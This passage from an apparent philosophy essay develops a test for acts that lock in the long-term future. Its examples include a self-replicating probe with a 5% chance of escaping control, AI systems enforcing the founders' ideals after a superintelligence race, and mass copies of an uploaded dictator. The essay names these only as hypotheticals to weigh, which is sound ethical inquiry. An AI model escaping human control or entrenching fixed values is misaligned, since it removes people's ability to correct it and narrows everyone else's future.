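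"Predictably" has to cover unlikely effects, or the test would allow a replicator with only a 5% chance of escaping control. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way, even when it remains very unlikely. Nobody would face the replicator's 5% risk if it stayed on the ground, so that risk counts. A child could also become a tyrant, but so could any child born in her place. The parents therefore have no reason to think that having her rather than another child makes tyranny more likely.

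"Can't later correct" has to cover people who are able to make a correction but whom no good reason could persuade to make it. Otherwise the ruler would pass the test by pointing out that he is free to change his mind. It also has to cover corrections that would be seriously wrong to make, such as erasing a million minds. "Other people" has to include fellow members of a group, or each of the 51 citizens who made themselves unable to support a reform could say that she had changed only herself.

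The combined test still gives some wrong results. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The test appears to rule out this ban, because it takes away an option that a future majority can't restore by amending the constitution. But that option would let a single majority take away nearly everyone else's options. An exception for acts that protect more options than they remove would solve this, though anyone who wanted to launch police probes across the galaxy would claim it too. A stricter exception might cover only rules that preserve later people's power to decide other matters. The ban on abolishing democracy would qualify more easily than the American rule about the Senate.

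The test can also miss acts whose effects nobody foresees. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the founders' liberal ideals. Nobody in 1787 could have predicted that. But the test needn't have caught the founding, because the alternatives would close only with the later decision to have AI systems enforce those ideals, and people could apply the test then.

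### Would every child escape?

The combined test doesn't catch having an ordinary child, partly because parents can't control how their child turns out. According to Shiller, one couple could pass on about 70 trillion combinations of chromosomes. The child also meets friends, teachers and books that her parents didn't choose, and she may reject what her parents taught her. Parents strongly influence their children's religion and politics, so the difference between an ordinary child and a designed one is a matter of degree. But an ordinary upbringing usually leaves an adult able to reconsider the views she was raised with.

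None of this follows from being a child. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and made enough copies to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Each copy would be a new person, in some ways like a descendant, but without the shuffling that makes children differ from their parents. A few hundred thousand such copies could close far more options than the 130 million or so ordinary children born every year, because the copies would all want the same things and hold the posts from which others might have opposed them.

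If parents could permanently set their children's convictions, one child designed this way would hardly narrow anyone else's future, though she would have a complaint of her own. But if a million sets of parents chose the same conviction, they would narrow other people's futures, even if the number of births stayed the same. Having children therefore passes the test not simply because there are few of them, but because their values vary and can change, and technology could remove both of those features. By the same reasoning, creating a digital mind might pass the test as easily as having a child, if the mind could revise its values and nobody mass-copied it.

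Ordinary births also pass the test partly because people die and make room for the next generation. If people stopped ageing and each couple still had two children at around age 30, the population would grow by one generation every 30 years. After 3,000 years, a hundred extra generations would be alive and need somewhere to live. Later people could have fewer children, but they couldn't rightly remove the people already there. A rule that leaves out births today might then need to include them.

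### Small choices that add up

Hanson raises a problem for any test that people apply to one act at a time. He argues that local choices are often correlated because people share expectations and desires and respond to one another. Within a few decades, such choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even if possible in principle. He thinks irreversible change of this kind is quite common. For example, no single driver made cities depend on cars or could have prevented it.

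The reasoning that cleared ordinary acts depended on the assumption that their unpredictable effects have no common direction. Suppose each of 10,000 people pushes society one step towards or away from some outcome. If they choose at random, society will typically end up about 100 steps from where it began. If 51% of them push towards the outcome, it will move 200 steps closer on average. With a billion people, random choices typically move society about 32,000 steps, while a 51% majority moves it 20 million. A bias too small to notice in any one family can therefore determine the direction in which a country changes.

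When ultrasound let couples learn the sex of a fetus, many in China and India who wanted a son aborted girls. No single couple noticeably narrowed anyone's future, but together they skewed the sex ratio. China's 2010 census recorded about 118 boys born for every 100 girls, so at least 15% of those boys won't be able to marry a woman of their own age from their own country. Later parents can restore the balance for later generations, but not for those men.

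A rule could address this without restricting having children. In 1994 India banned clinics from telling parents the sex of a fetus. Doctors have often broken the law, but it sensibly targeted the service that let millions of couples act on the same preference. If a company sold a treatment that fixed children's convictions, regulators could likewise consider what would happen if many parents bought it, rather than whether one purchase would do much harm.

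This only partly answers Hanson. Regulators can control a clinic more easily than a shared taste or a slow change in manners, and preventing every such change would require the world government he fears. A workable rule probably has to allow some accumulated changes, even though a few of them may close more options than a launch would.

### Where to draw the line

A bright line is the easiest rule to follow, and Peppiatt comes closest to proposing one, at the edge of the solar system. Such a rule plainly permits having children. But if it covered everything that crosses the line, it would forbid a tiny probe that only photographs another star, while still allowing a ruler on Earth to make his convictions permanent.

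Other writers, including MacAskill and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, treat lock-in as a matter of degree. Ord's concern with "substantial" aspects of the future also implies a threshold. This approach can treat a small foreclosure differently from a large one, but people have to choose a number or trust someone's judgement.

People could also get around a threshold by dividing one large act into many small ones. Suppose six futures are equally likely, which amounts to 2.58 bits of uncertainty, and the rule stops any act that removes more than half a bit. Ten acts that each remove a fifth of a bit would all pass, and together they would leave only 0.58 bits. Counting the running total would prevent this, but whoever acted first could then use up the whole allowance, and the rule might stop a harmless act only because it came later. A threshold low enough to stop all ten acts might also stop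 an election or a new railway.

People can better tell in advance what they may do if the forbidden acts are listed by name. Ord's examples of actions that could lock in much of the future include genetically improving human biology and giving people the freedom to adopt a great variety of new biological forms. MacAskill lists the settlement of space, the design of new beings, and strong self-modification among the events that could have extremely lasting effects. Neither presents these as a complete list of acts to forbid, and neither includes ordinary parenthood. A list can miss acts nobody has thought of yet, just as a list of dangerous technologies written in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons. It can also be too broad, since treating a disease by editing a gene might count as improving human biology, although it would give a child more options.

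Hanson comes closest to denying that a useful line exists, though he thinks limited pauses might be possible. If practically irreversible change is common, and every decade brings more of it, separating option-foreclosing acts from ordinary life may look hopeless. A society that drew no line would never delay a parent by mistake, but it would also have no rule against a replicator that can't be recalled. Some cases are clear even without a sharp boundary. Nobody can say exactly how many copies of a mind are too many, but one ordinary child and a billion copies with fixed values are both far from the boundary, on opposite sides.

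A short list of acts, which people revise by applying the combined test, would probably make the fewest serious mistakes. It could exempt having a child, so that no official had to estimate a child's effect on the distant future. It could cover the sale of treatments that permanently set a child's convictions, and leave alone treatments that prevent disease. The hardest entries to write would concern technologies that can do both, because a clinic that can remove a child's tendency to despair may also be able to remove her tendency to doubt.
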